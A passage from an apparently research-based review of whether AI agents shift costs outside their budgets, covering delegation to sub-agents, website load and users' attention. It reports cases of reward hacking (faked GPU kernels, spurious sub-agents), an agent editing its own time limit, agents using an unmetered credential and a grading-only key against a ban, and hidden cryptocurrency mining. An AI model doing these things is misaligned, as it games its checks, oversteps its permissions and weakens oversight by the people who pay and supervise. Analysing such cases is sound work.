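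Cheating can also keep a model from learning the real task. In a typical hack described by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Dr. Kernel*, the program contained a new kernel but never ran it. They trained one model with a check that rejected any program that ran none of its own kernels, and another without the check. The model without it stopped improving after about 50 training steps. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports similar hacks, including programs that ran a kernel but ignored its results.

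These programs, like the copies in *Kevin*, faked a kernel instead of hiding its running time. So a reward for speed doesn't always lead to hidden work, even when the incentive is strong. Faking a kernel may be easier for an agent to discover.

### Evolved programs

Programs that evolve by mutation and selection exploited time limits before language models did. GenProg repairs software by making random changes to a faulty program and keeping the versions that pass more tests. In a 2013 conference talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Westley Weimer reported that GenProg had created programs that "sleep forever". The tests checked for infinite loops by measuring processor use. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) explains that sleeping didn't count towards the limit because the program wasn't computing anything, but anyone waiting for the program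 would still have lost time.

Weimer also mentioned programs that sent developers so many emails that Amazon, which hosted the experiment, warned the researchers about spam. The emails did burden other people, but Weimer gave no indication that sending them helped the programs save a metered resource.

A recent experiment varied the price of running time directly. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, evolved programs of 32 bytes that alternated between two phases. In the test phase, a program had to calculate a formula, and in the interaction phase it could copy itself over a neighbour. A program that passed the test after $k$ steps entered the interaction phase with probability

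$$p = 1 - C\,\frac{k}{512}$$

where $C$ sets the price of a step. Steps in the interaction phase were free.

Cicala and colleagues ran 100 simulations at each of eight time penalties. As the penalty rose, programs took fewer steps in the test, mostly because they stopped as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of simulations, programs also evolved to distinguish the test from the interaction phase. One memory slot was always zero in the interaction phase but usually held another number in the test, and these programs stopped early only when it wasn't zero. Such programs became more common as the penalty rose, although the correlation was weak (0.21).

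Stopping early really did save work here, because a program in the test phase had no neighbour to copy itself over. But the result shows that selection can produce programs that behave differently when their steps are metered, even though a 32-byte program has no concept of a meter.

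## Do agents hand work to sub-agents and extra processes that nobody charges for?

Agents that can start sub-agents often do, and the sub-agents usually raise the total bill. Moonshot AI trained a model to delegate under a budget that didn't count most of its sub-agents' steps, and the model delegated more as training went on. But Moonshot also rewarded delegation directly. None of the studies below compares a budget that counts sub-agents with one that doesn't.

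### How delegation works

To delegate, the main agent writes a message describing a subtask, and the harness starts a separate model run with that message. This sub-agent has its own context, which is the text a model reads at each step. The main agent never reads the pages and files the sub-agent goes through, only the report it sends back, which is often short. The main agent can run many sub-agents at once.

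This separation can save tokens. Suppose an agent has to read ten documents of 20,000 tokens each, one per step. Because the harness resends the history, the agent reads the first document ten times, the second nine times and so on, for a total of 1.1 million tokens. If it gives each document to a sub-agent and gets back a 500-token report, the sub-agents read 200,000 tokens in total and the main agent reads 5,000. Delegation is cheaper even if the provider charges only a tenth of the normal price for text the model has already read. The single agent's reading then costs as much as 290,000 new tokens, compared with 205,000 with sub-agents.

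This would be harmless substitution, but a budget that counts only the main agent's tokens would greatly exaggerate the saving. It would show a fall of more than 99 percent, when total tokens fell by 81 percent. It would also show the same 5,000 tokens if every sub-agent had used a million tokens on its document. A designer can fix this by counting all delegated work against the budget of the agent that started it.

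### Counting only the longest branch

Some budgets leave out most of the sub-agents' work on purpose. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on one of Moonshot's models, the Kimi team divides a run into stages. In each stage, the main agent either uses a tool itself or starts a group of sub-agents that work in parallel. The team then limits the run's *critical steps*:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)$$

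Here $S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}$ is the number of steps the main agent takes in stage $t$, normally one, and $S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}$ is the number taken by sub-agent $i$. Only the sub-agent with the most steps counts in each stage. These are three possible runs of one stage, in each of which the main agent takes one step:

| Sub-agents | Critical steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10, with 20 steps each | 21 | 201 |
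| 20, with 20 steps each | 21 | 401 |
| 9 with 10 steps each, and 1 with 40 | 41 | 131 |

Doubling the number of sub-agents nearly doubles the work but leaves the critical steps at 21. The third run does the least work but has the most critical steps. In the constrained decision problem, a step on any branch except the longest uses none of the budget, so an eleventh sub-agent in the first run would use none as long as it took no more than 20 steps.

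A designer may accept this because critical steps roughly measure how long the user waits. If each step takes 5 seconds, 201 steps in a row take almost 17 minutes, while 21 critical steps take less than 2. At $30 an hour, the 15 minutes saved are worth $7.50. If the sub-agents duplicate some of each other's work and the job takes 401 steps instead of 201, the extra steps cost $2 at one cent each, which is still less than the value of the time saved. But the saved minutes are worth much less if the user does something else in the meantime, and the extra steps still cost $2.

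### How Moonshot trained an orchestrator

Moonshot calls the main agent the orchestrator. During training, the Kimi team updated only the orchestrator and used fixed earlier versions of the model as sub-agents. This avoids having to work out which sub-agent deserves credit for a correct answer. The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

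The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final result. The first term rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents. The team added this reward because an orchestrator in training tends to settle into doing everything itself, which they call *serial collapse*. Training can't reinforce delegation if the orchestrator never delegates, just as it can't reinforce asking questions if an agent never asks its user one.

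A reward for starting sub-agents can lead to the opposite failure. The team describes *spurious parallelism*, a form of reward hacking in which the orchestrator starts many sub-agents without dividing the task meaningfully. The second term, $r_{\text{finish}}$, is meant to prevent this by rewarding the share of subtasks that the sub-agents complete.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first term adds 0.01 to the reward for each sub-agent and the finishing term adds 0.5 times the share of subtasks completed. Five sub-agents that all complete useful subtasks score 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. Fifty sub-agents with meaningless instructions, none of which complete anything, score 0.5, slightly less. But fifty sub-agents with trivial subtasks, such as reporting today's date, would all finish and score 1.0. The finishing term therefore stops the orchestrator from gaining by assigning impossible subtasks,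 but not by assigning trivial ones.

The team's other safeguard was *annealing*, which here meant gradually reducing $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training. By the end, only the result earned a reward, so starting sub-agents for their own sake no longer raised the reward. It didn't lower the reward either, as long as the extra sub-agents weren't slower than the slowest useful one. An orchestrator that had learned early in training to start extra sub-agents would therefore have had little incentive to stop.

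The training tasks also encouraged the orchestrator to delegate. They included searches across many independent sources and downloads of large numbers of files, which a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls. The prompts didn't tell the orchestrator to work in parallel. In its announcement of the model, Kimi describes the limit on critical steps as a bottleneck that makes sequential work impractical.

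Accuracy and the average amount of parallel work rose during training. The theory predicts this when the orchestrator's own steps count against the budget and additional sub-agents add almost nothing. However, the direct reward for starting sub-agents would have had the same effect, at least early on. The team could have separated the two explanations by training a second orchestrator with the same reward and a limit on all steps, but they don't report such a comparison.

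On WideSearch, a test of gathering information from many sources, the system reached a given level of accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster with sub-agents than without. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, sub-agents raised accuracy from 60.6 to 78.4 percent. The main text of *Kimi K2.5* doesn't give the total steps or tokens for these runs, so we can't compare the time saved with the extra computation. The limits on the BrowseComp runs allowed a lot of extra computation, since the main agent could take at most 15 steps but each sub-agent could take 100, and the system as a whole can use up to 100 sub-agents.

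Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed 84 works and considers Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding agents that also delegate, but neither company has disclosed whether it trained them to do so. Zhang found no explicit method in the surveyed works for training a system to decide when to stop, although that decision largely determines how much a group of agents spends.

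### Training without a cost term

For comparison, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, trained a main agent and its sub-agents to do web research. They rewarded only correct final answers, with no bonus for delegating or for speed and no penalty for using tokens or steps.

They compared three ways of assigning credit. One updated only the main agent, as Moonshot did. Another updated all the agents and gave every sub-agent the same credit as the team. The third, which they call LEAD-RL, used a separate model to classify each sub-agent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. LEAD-RL didn't penalize helpful sub-agents when the team failed or reward harmful ones when the team succeeded.

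For BrowseComp, Wu and colleagues report critical steps and a "speedup", which is total steps divided by critical steps. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of total steps.

| Training | Accuracy | Critical steps | Speedup | All steps (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 403 | 1.35 | 540 |
| Main agent only | 70.4% | 422 | 1.42 | 600 |
| All agents, shared credit | 71.0% | 323 | 1.39 | 450 |
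| All agents, LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 244 | 1.71 | 420 |

When training updated only the main agent, the system took about 10 percent more steps in total and did slightly more of them in parallel. If a budget had covered only the main agent's steps, a developer could easily have blamed the budget for this increase. With LEAD-RL, total work fell by more than a fifth and critical steps by 39.5 percent, though nothing in the reward favoured either reduction. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports reduced the need for follow-up searches, but they didn't test this.

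The direction of change can also depend on the test questions. On a separate validation set, critical steps grew substantially during both other kinds of training, including the shared-credit version, which ended up with fewer critical steps than the starting model on BrowseComp. Sub-agent use can therefore rise or fall a good deal without any budget, so the growth in parallel work during Moonshot's training is weak evidence about the effect of its budget.

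### What sub-agents cost

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (November 2026) priced every request made by coding agents, including requests from their sub-agents. They had Codex build whole programs from a specification, either working alone or with the option of using up to 20 sub-agents at once. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks and scored each program by the share of hidden tests it passed.

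| Benchmark and model | Score, alone | Score, with sub-agents | Cost, alone | Cost, with sub-agents | Minutes, alone | Minutes, with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 | 26.6 | 19.3 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 | 39.3 | 40.2 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 | 18.0 | 24.0 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 | 60.8 | 52.4 |

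Using sub-agents cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much and raised the score by 1 to 5 points. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same version on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so the gain is small compared with the usual variation between runs. With GPT-6.1 Sol, about half of the gain came from a single task. At equal cost, the agent working alone did at least as well.

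Sub-agents did not reliably save time either. They shortened the runs in two of the four comparisons and lengthened them in the other two. On NL2Repo, they saved 7.3 minutes for an extra $8.54, or about $70 an hour. A user whose time is worth $30 an hour would also need to value the three extra points for the extra spending to be worthwhile. A budget that counted only minutes would show a 27 percent saving on these tasks and leave out the nearly fourfold increase in cost.

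Lyu and colleagues tried running the sub-agents on GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs about a twentieth as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. Runs still cost more than with a single agent, and the scores were lower on both benchmarks.

Much of what the sub-agents did on hard tasks was extra checking. ProgramBench gives the agent a working copy of the program it has to rebuild, so it can compare its version with the original. On 16 hard tasks, sub-agents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points and nearly quadrupled its cost. Without sub-agents, adding one sentence that told the agent to examine the original program thoroughly before starting raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by half. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked longer on its own before stopping. The extra sentence didn't help it, and sub-agents raised its score by only 2.8 points.

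This mostly isn't cost shifting, because the sub-agents did work that the single agent would have skipped, the same user paid for all of it, and the agents had no token budget. The main agent still delegated in every run, starting a median of 7 to 10 sub-agents, so heavy delegation doesn't require a tight budget.

In some longer runs, Lyu and colleagues told the main agent to use sub-agents aggressively and said that "Token and API cost do not matter at all". Those runs averaged about $500 each with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with less than $20 for an ordinary run. They also continued until a time budget of several hours ran out, so the instruction can't explain the whole difference.

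Delegation also tends to cost more in other kinds of work, with exceptions. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on office and research tasks, measuring speed (in critical steps) separately from total cost. For most of the open-weight models, delegation improved success and speed but cost more. For the two closed models, it cost more and made both success and speed worse. Kimi-K3, a later Moonshot model, was more successful, faster and less expensive overall when it had specialised sub-agents.

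In *The Harness Effect*, Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) cite a report by Anthropic that single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. In their own test at the software company Writer, cost per task fell by 41 percent after a switch to a harness that allows sub-agents. But the new harness also summarised old history and made better use of cached text. These changes probably explain much of the saving, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delegation.

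### Does a tighter budget lead to more delegation?

To test for cost shifting, a researcher would vary the main agent's budget, leave sub-agents uncharged and record how many it starts. *APEX-Accounting* includes both halves of this experiment, but in separate harnesses. The researchers varied the budget from $1 to $50 a task in a harness without sub-agents. They recorded delegation in a harness that allows sub-agents, but didn't vary the budget there. The capped agents couldn't start sub-agents, so the question of whether the dollar caps covered them doesn't arise.

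Models differed greatly in how much they delegated the same accounting tasks:

| Model | Runs with delegation | Sub-agents per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 4.9 |
| GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.5 | 69–89% | 2.3–3.2 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code, Muse Spark 1.1 | 37–40% | 1.1–1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B | 12–13% | 0.2–0.4 |

Delegation had little to do with success. Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 delegated the most, but their scores in this harness were within a point of their scores without sub-agents. Only Grok 4.5 improved significantly, by 7.5 points. The researchers concluded that delegation is more a trait of each model than a way to raise scores. If so, a budget that excludes sub-agents will leave far more work uncounted for some models than for others, even if no model changes its behavior in response to the budget.

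The standard limit in this benchmark was 5 million tokens per task. When a run reached it, the harness cancelled any active sub-agents, so the main agent couldn't collect their unreturned results after its own allowance ran out. It is unclear from the description of the limit whether the sub-agents' tokens counted towards it. If they didn't, an agent could still have delegated heavily before reaching the limit.

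Ding and colleagues developed a measure that could help with such a test. They marked 77 of their 166 tasks as ones a main agent can do efficiently alone, and they count any delegation on those tasks as unnecessary. A rise in unnecessary delegation when the main agent's budget got tighter would be much better evidence of cost shifting than a rise in delegation overall. Their published comparison varies the models and the kinds of sub-agent but not the budget.

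### The AI Scientist

An agent can also start ordinary programs that keep running, multiply or fill up a disk. The best-known case comes from *The AI Scientist*, which Lu, Lu and colleagues presented in 2024 with the Japanese company Sakana AI. Their system used existing language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and draft papers about the results. The researchers limited how long each experiment could run.

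They reported three incidents. In one run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of processes grew until someone had to step in. In another, it changed an experiment to save a copy of the model after every training update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. When some experiments ran past the time limit, it tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiments faster.

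Many people took these incidents as early signs of an AI system escaping human control. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss risks from AI, argued that the system had only wasted storage and hadn't broken any rule or escaped a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. Lu and colleagues wrote that their code had very little sandboxing, so the system had almost no barrier to breach.

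The reply is convincing about the storage. Saving a copy after every update makes an experiment slower, if anything, so it wouldn't have helped the system stay within its time limit. The copies used unmetered storage without reducing the metered time, so they were waste rather than cost shifting. They still show why limiting only time is risky, since the limit didn't stop a careless line of code from filling a disk.

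The reply is less convincing about the time limit, which was an explicit restriction even though the system could edit the code that enforced it. The system tried to enlarge its budget by extending the limit, which is closer to breaking a rule or tampering with a meter than to moving work outside the budget. The researchers also hadn't trained the models under these limits, so the attempt was improvised and can't show what models learn from training under a budget.

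The relaunching is harder to classify. New processes use processor time and memory that a limit on one experiment may not cover, so an agent could in principle use them to do more work within its limit. But Lu and colleagues don't report that the extra processes did any useful part of the experiment, and a simple programming mistake would have looked the same.

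## Do agents draw on other people's services and accounts?

Agents have used accounts and hardware that nobody gave them for that purpose. Few cases are documented, and the two with figures or traces are small. In one experiment, an agent found a model account that its budget didn't cover and confirmed that using it left its balance unchanged. In another, an agent made training data with an account meant only for grading. A third report describes an agent mining cryptocurrency on a company's GPUs, which doesn't look like a response to a budget. Automated traffic places a much larger burden on websites, but the available figures mostly reflect what companies chose to collect.

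### A research budget with a second account

In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built an environment where an AI agent tries to raise another model's benchmark score by training it on new examples, changing the training settings or rewriting its harness. The agent works in a small container without a GPU and sends the heavy work to five services, which train the model, run it, test it, supply temporary computers, and give access to stronger models that can write training examples or grade answers.

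Each run has a budget, usually $500. Before carrying out a request, a service checks that the agent has permission and money left, and afterwards it records the cost. The agent sees these costs and can look up its balance at any time. Once the money runs out, the agent can't do anything else that costs money, and any training in progress stops.

| Resource | Counts against the budget? |
|---|---|
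| Training the model | Yes |
| Running the model | Yes |
| Requests to stronger models | Yes |
| The agent's own reasoning | No |
| The final test of the finished system | No |

It's unclear whether time on the temporary computers counts toward the budget. Meng and colleagues write that the agent's use of the services is charged to the budget, but their list of actual charges doesn't include these computers.

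They also don't explain why they paid for the agent's own reasoning separately, but the design suggests a reason. The budget is meant to measure how well an agent spends money on experiments. Suppose two agents each use 20 million tokens on their own reasoning, at $2 per million for one and $15 per million for the other. If this came out of the $500, the first would have $460 left for experiments and the second only $200, so the comparison would depend heavily on token prices. Separate billing avoids this, but it also leaves an account whose charges don't count against the budget.

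Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, found that account in one run. Shortly after starting, it found the credentials for its own model in its container. It used them in test programs that sent requests to about 14 models and checked its balance before and after each request. The balance didn't change. A separate AI agent that monitors every run reported the requests, and the researchers stopped the run. By then, 15 requests had succeeded, using about 102,000 tokens worth $0.06 at list prices.

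Six cents is about a hundredth of one percent of the budget, but the account could have saved the agent much more. In a different run, Opus 5 collected about 2,600 worked examples and trained nine versions of the model, and the whole run cost $468.99. An agent with a second account could have produced examples like these without any charge to its budget. Somebody has to pay for the tokens on either account, so the full cost could have stayed the same, with less of it charged to the budget.

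Of all the cases here, this one looks most like the cost shifting that the theory predicts, because the agent had a metered service and an unmetered substitute and checked that the meter didn't count the substitute. But the budget may not have been the cause. None of the reported runs used up its budget, and in the main comparison the six research models spent between 6.5 and 83 percent of theirs. Doubling the budget to $1,000 raised the score in three of four comparisons, but only slightly in two of those three, so the shadow price of the budget was probably low. But an agent can't know this at the start of a run, and might save money in case it runs short later.

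The agent had permission to use only one stronger model, Opus 5, for training examples, but the second account gave it access to many others. If the agent used that account to get a different teacher model, it was getting around the restriction on models more than the price. The balance checks also have two possible explanations, since an agent might make them to find a free channel or just to learn what a request costs. Meng and colleagues don't report any reason that the agent gave.

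In another run, this time without internet access, Opus 5 tried to set up an evaluation so that it could record the requests the evaluation sent, but the network rules blocked it. Recording these requests wouldn't obviously have saved any money, which suggests that the model also tests the limits of its environment for reasons unrelated to cost.

Meng and colleagues report results from 41 runs and exclude the one they stopped, so the budget hack occurred in one of at least 42 runs. Opus 5 was the research agent in 13 of the 41, so for that model the hack occurred in one of at least 14. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate, and Meng and colleagues don't report how often their monitor misses this kind of behaviour.

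### An evaluation key used to make training data

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a similar job with a budget of time instead of money. Each agent had 10 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU, to improve a small language model's score on a benchmark. The limit didn't cover the agent's own tokens, which cost $4.62 in one example run. Rank and colleagues estimated that the GPU time for a run cost up to about $30.

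Two of the seven benchmarks, on creative writing and health advice, use an OpenAI model as the grader, so the agents needed a key to an OpenAI account. An agent could also use this key to have a stronger model write training examples, which would take almost no GPU work and add to the researchers' bill. Rank and colleagues therefore put a notice in the grading program that banned any use of the key except grading. They found that the notice made generating training examples this way much less common.

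They found one violation after adding the notice. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI coding model, was training a 4-billion-parameter model for creative writing. About two and a half hours into the run, it wrote that generating data with OpenAI's API was "disallowed" and switched to public datasets. Several rounds of training then produced models that output garbled text. About seven hours in, with about three hours left, the agent considered using the API to generate 200 to 500 prompts and responses, then ran a program that called a small OpenAI model, without mentioning the ban again.

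Rank and colleagues think the ban had probably dropped out of the agent's context. A harness has to compress old history when a session gets too long, and this can remove a rule. The explanation is plausible because this model's context holds 400,000 tokens, while its runs averaged about 964,000. It also fits the fact that the agent changed its plan when it first noticed the rule. But the published trace doesn't rule out that the agent still had access to the rule and ignored it after so many failures.

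If the rule had disappeared, the agent broke it unknowingly and was simply choosing between a slow method and a quick one. The time limit would favour the quick one, because using the API took up almost none of the remaining GPU hours. But better training data would have been attractive even without a deadline. Many agents in the benchmark stopped well before their 10 hours were up, so time wasn't always scarce.

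Codex Max made three attempts at each of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark. Eight combinations use the OpenAI grader, so the agent had the key in about 24 runs of the main comparison. Rank and colleagues know of one run in which it misused the key, though the paper's abstract refers to such misuse in the plural. Agents broke other rules far more often. An audit of newly added agents flagged 23 cases of contamination, in which agents had trained on test questions or material derived from them, which is cheating but doesn't shift the cost of the work to anyone else.

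### Mining cryptocurrency on a company's GPUs

The most widely reported case comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes how a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba built ROME, a model for software tasks. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing large numbers of calculations.

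The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's records with their own logs, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with runs in which an agent was using tools and executing code. They report that an agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted GPUs from training to mining, which raised the team's costs. Neither was requested or needed to complete the tasks.

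Because of this last detail, the case is better described as resource diversion than as cost shifting. Mining doesn't do any part of the task, so it doesn't move the task's cost elsewhere. If the agent had a limit of 50 steps and used three to start a mining program, it would have 47 left for its real work. In the terms of the earlier inequality, the metered saving $\Delta C$ is negative, so mining doesn't help the agent stay within its budget even when the GPU time is free. A budget on steps or tokens would, if anything, slightly discourage mining. An agent that could spend its earnings on something it needed for the task would be an exception, but the team doesn't describe one.

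The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of using tools during reinforcement learning. In discussions of AI risk, "instrumental" usually describes something an agent does because it helps with a further goal, such as getting money to complete a task. The team doesn't identify such a goal. The phrase may mean only that the behaviour was a by-product, which would make it more like *The AI Scientist*'s waste of disk space than a strategy.

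The team doesn't report how many GPUs the agent used, how long the mining lasted, whether it earned anything or who would have received the money. It also doesn't report what the agent's task was, whether the agent had a budget, or whether the runs with mining scored higher than others. Without the scores, we can't tell whether training would have made mining more or less likely.

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) and The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) both attribute the mining to ROME, but the team's own account leaves open which model did it. The account links the behaviour to reinforcement learning, yet it appears in a section on preparing training data and begins with the collection of example runs. The team collected such runs by having several existing models attempt the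 tasks, so one of those models could have been responsible.

Alibaba and the team did not immediately reply to Axios's request for comment. A post on X that circulated as Alibaba's follow-up then gave a milder account. It said that a model working in an isolated sandbox was investigating unusual processor use on a server and simulated a mining program so that there would be something suspicious to find. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier account of diverted GPUs and a connection to an outside computer, unless the two describe different incidents.

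The team's first warning came from the firewall, not from the training curves. Under either account, a meter that covers an agent's steps or tokens can look normal while the agent uses other hardware for something unrelated to its task.

### What automated traffic costs websites

In the cases above, the costs fell on the people running the experiments or their employers, but when a program reads a website, somebody else pays to serve the pages. The best figures come from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, by three of its staff (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025), reports that demand had grown significantly since the start of 2024, especially for the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons. According to *Mining the commons*, an article on AI companies' use of Wikipedia, the bandwidth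 used to download such files rose by 50 percent from January 2024. Slides from the Wikimedia Foundation attribute the increase largely to automated programs (bots).

Bots are also more expensive to serve than people. A large website keeps copies of its popular pages on servers close to its readers, and sending one of these copies is cheap. A request for a page that few people read usually has to go to the central data centre, which costs more. Human readers mostly want the same popular pages, whereas a *crawler*, a program that collects pages in bulk, also goes through the obscure ones. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) gives the Foundation's figures, in which bots made up about 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of the most expensive traffic. These shares imply that a page view by a bot led to about 3.4 times as much expensive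 traffic as a page view by a person:

$$\frac{65/35}{35/65} \approx 3.4$$

The traffic also takes up staff time. According to heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia*, the team that keeps the sites running is constantly interrupted and repeatedly has to block bots so that people can use Wikipedia undisturbed. The crawlers also visit the Foundation's bug tracker and the site where its programmers review code, according to its slides.

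In March 2026, the Foundation began to limit how many requests a program can make through its APIs. Tweed (2026) announced the change for the Foundation in *New global API rate limits* and called the load "unsustainable". About a third of API requests came from unidentified sources, and the Foundation wanted to reduce that share. The first limits applied to anonymous requests, so they could also affect a volunteer's small program that had nothing to do with AI. Other users would then bear some of the burden that heavy users had put on the Foundation.

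Smaller organisations report similar trouble. LWN, a news site about Linux, told its readers in January 2025 that AI scrapers were slowing the site down for everyone, in what amounted to a denial-of-service attack. Techdirt reports that many open-source software projects are struggling with aggressive crawlers. Crossref's *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026) announced new limits on a free service that many libraries and research databases use to look up publications. Crossref expected the limits to affect only a few users, who were sending large numbers of complex requests from several internet addresses. This shows that a few heavy users can strain a free service, but the announcement didn't mention AI, so those users may not have been AI agents.

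These figures show that an unmetered resource can be expensive for whoever supplies it, but they don't give the cost in money or show how much of the traffic came from AI agents. heise online notes that the Foundation doesn't identify the operators of the bots. A crawler that gathers training data and an agent that looks something up for a user can both appear in a website's logs as automated requests.

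### Company decisions and learned behaviour

Most of this load probably doesn't come from anything an agent learned. A typical crawler is an ordinary program that follows links and saves what it finds, and its operators decide which sites it visits and how fast. The Wikimedia Foundation's slides list problems such as several teams at one company collecting the same pages separately, crawlers that ignore a site's published rules for bots, and crawlers that get around its rate limits. Such a company has much the same incentive as a hospital under a partial budget. It pays its own engineers and computing bills but not the website's, so a second team may find it cheaper to download everything again than to ask the first team for a copy.

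The largest number in this area also concerns an alleged company decision. *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (Morales, 2026) reports Anthropic's accusation that Alibaba held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, about 1,150 per account, between April and June 2026 to *distill* it (train another model on its answers). If the accusation is true, people planned the operation, so it would not show how an agent behaves under a budget, even if software sent every message.

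*AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* (Downing, 2026) describes a fleet of AI agents that took data from Alibaba's map service and made 1,810 scans in one day. Some runs used the label "claude", but researchers suspected Tencent because a name in the web traffic pointed to its Hunyuan models. The case doesn't settle whether the agents themselves chose to draw on another company's service. If someone told them to collect map data, that person chose to use Alibaba's service as a source. The number of scans also doesn't show what they cost Alibaba.

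When an agent can decide how many pages to fetch for a task, its habits affect the load on websites. Suppose it needs one fact and has a list of 50 pages that may contain it. If it reads one page per step and finds the fact on the sixth, it uses six steps and fetches six pages. If it fetches all 50 in one step and searches them with a short program, it uses only one step. An agent with a step budget therefore has reason to choose the second method, which puts about eight times as much load on the websites.

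Lamb and colleagues found that agents made more calls per step under step budgets, but those calls went to simulated apps, so they didn't burden any outside service. Measuring the effect on real websites would require counting the pages that agents fetch under different budgets, and none of the website operators' figures include that count.

Some companies now pay for heavy use. *Mining the commons* discusses the Wikimedia Foundation's paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. These deals can be read as a way for the Foundation to recover its costs, but the article warns that they come close to fencing off a shared resource for private gain. The companies pay some of the cost they cause, yet an agent has no reason to fetch fewer pages unless its own budget includes the charge.

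## Do agents shift work onto human attention?

An agent can use up people's time by asking them questions, handing over unchecked or unfinished work, or producing more than they can review. When training didn't penalize questions, some agents learned to ask more than was useful, but most of the untrained models that researchers have tested ask too few. People who receive AI-generated work report spending extra time on it. None of the studies below links this extra time to a budget on the agent.

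### Training with free questions

In the ten-check task, asking the user saved the agent tokens. The closest real experiment is in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which gave a 36-billion-parameter model vague instructions and a tool for asking a simulated user to clarify them, then trained it with reinforcement learning. One task was to find the functions in a codebase that a repair would need to change, and the other was web research.

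The simulated user rated each question by how much effort it took to answer. A question was low-effort if the full instructions contained the answer, medium-effort if the user had to think and then say "I don't know", and high-effort if the user had to do extra work, such as reading the code. The reward fell by 0.1 for each medium-effort question and by 0.5 for each high-effort one. It rose by 0.05 if all the questions were low-effort.

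With the bonus and penalties, the average number of questions per session rose from 0.5 to 1.2 during training, mostly because the agent asked more low-effort questions. High-effort questions stayed rare. When questions carried no penalty, the agent increasingly asked medium- and high-effort ones, which Sun and colleagues describe as lazy over-reliance on the user. High-effort questions in the code task required the user to inspect the code, which was the agent's job, so the agent was shifting its work onto the user.

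They also trained models with and without a reward for following the user's preferences, such as how often to ask:

| Rewards besides task success | Code task, score | Code task, low-effort sessions | Web task, score | Web task, low-effort sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 42.5% | 25.5 | 39.6% |
| Question effort | 55.5 | 87.2% | 26.6 | 47.4% |
| User preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% | 23.0 | 44.8% |
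| Both | 56.3 | 75.6% | 26.6 | 47.7% |

Adding the question reward doubled the share of low-effort sessions in the code task, and the task score rose in three of the four comparisons. The free questions therefore took up the user's time without reliably improving the work.

Each run also had a maximum output length, 32,000 tokens in the code task, so asking the user could save metered tokens. But Sun and colleagues kept this limit fixed, so they varied the penalty for using the user's time ($\mu$ in the earlier inequality) and not the pressure to save tokens ($\lambda$). Their result shows that penalizing questions prevents over-asking, but not that a token budget causes it.

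*Ask or Answer* (2026) also varied the penalty for asking a question. It trained a system to question people about a health belief before correcting it. The system seems to have asked 5.83 questions per conversation with no penalty and 3.00 with a penalty of 0.03 per question, while its overall score rose from 0.51 to 0.70.

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put a price on both questions and words. Their assistant answered queries that could be ambiguous, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could mean the men's or the women's team. It could guess, list an answer for each meaning or ask one question. The reward was:

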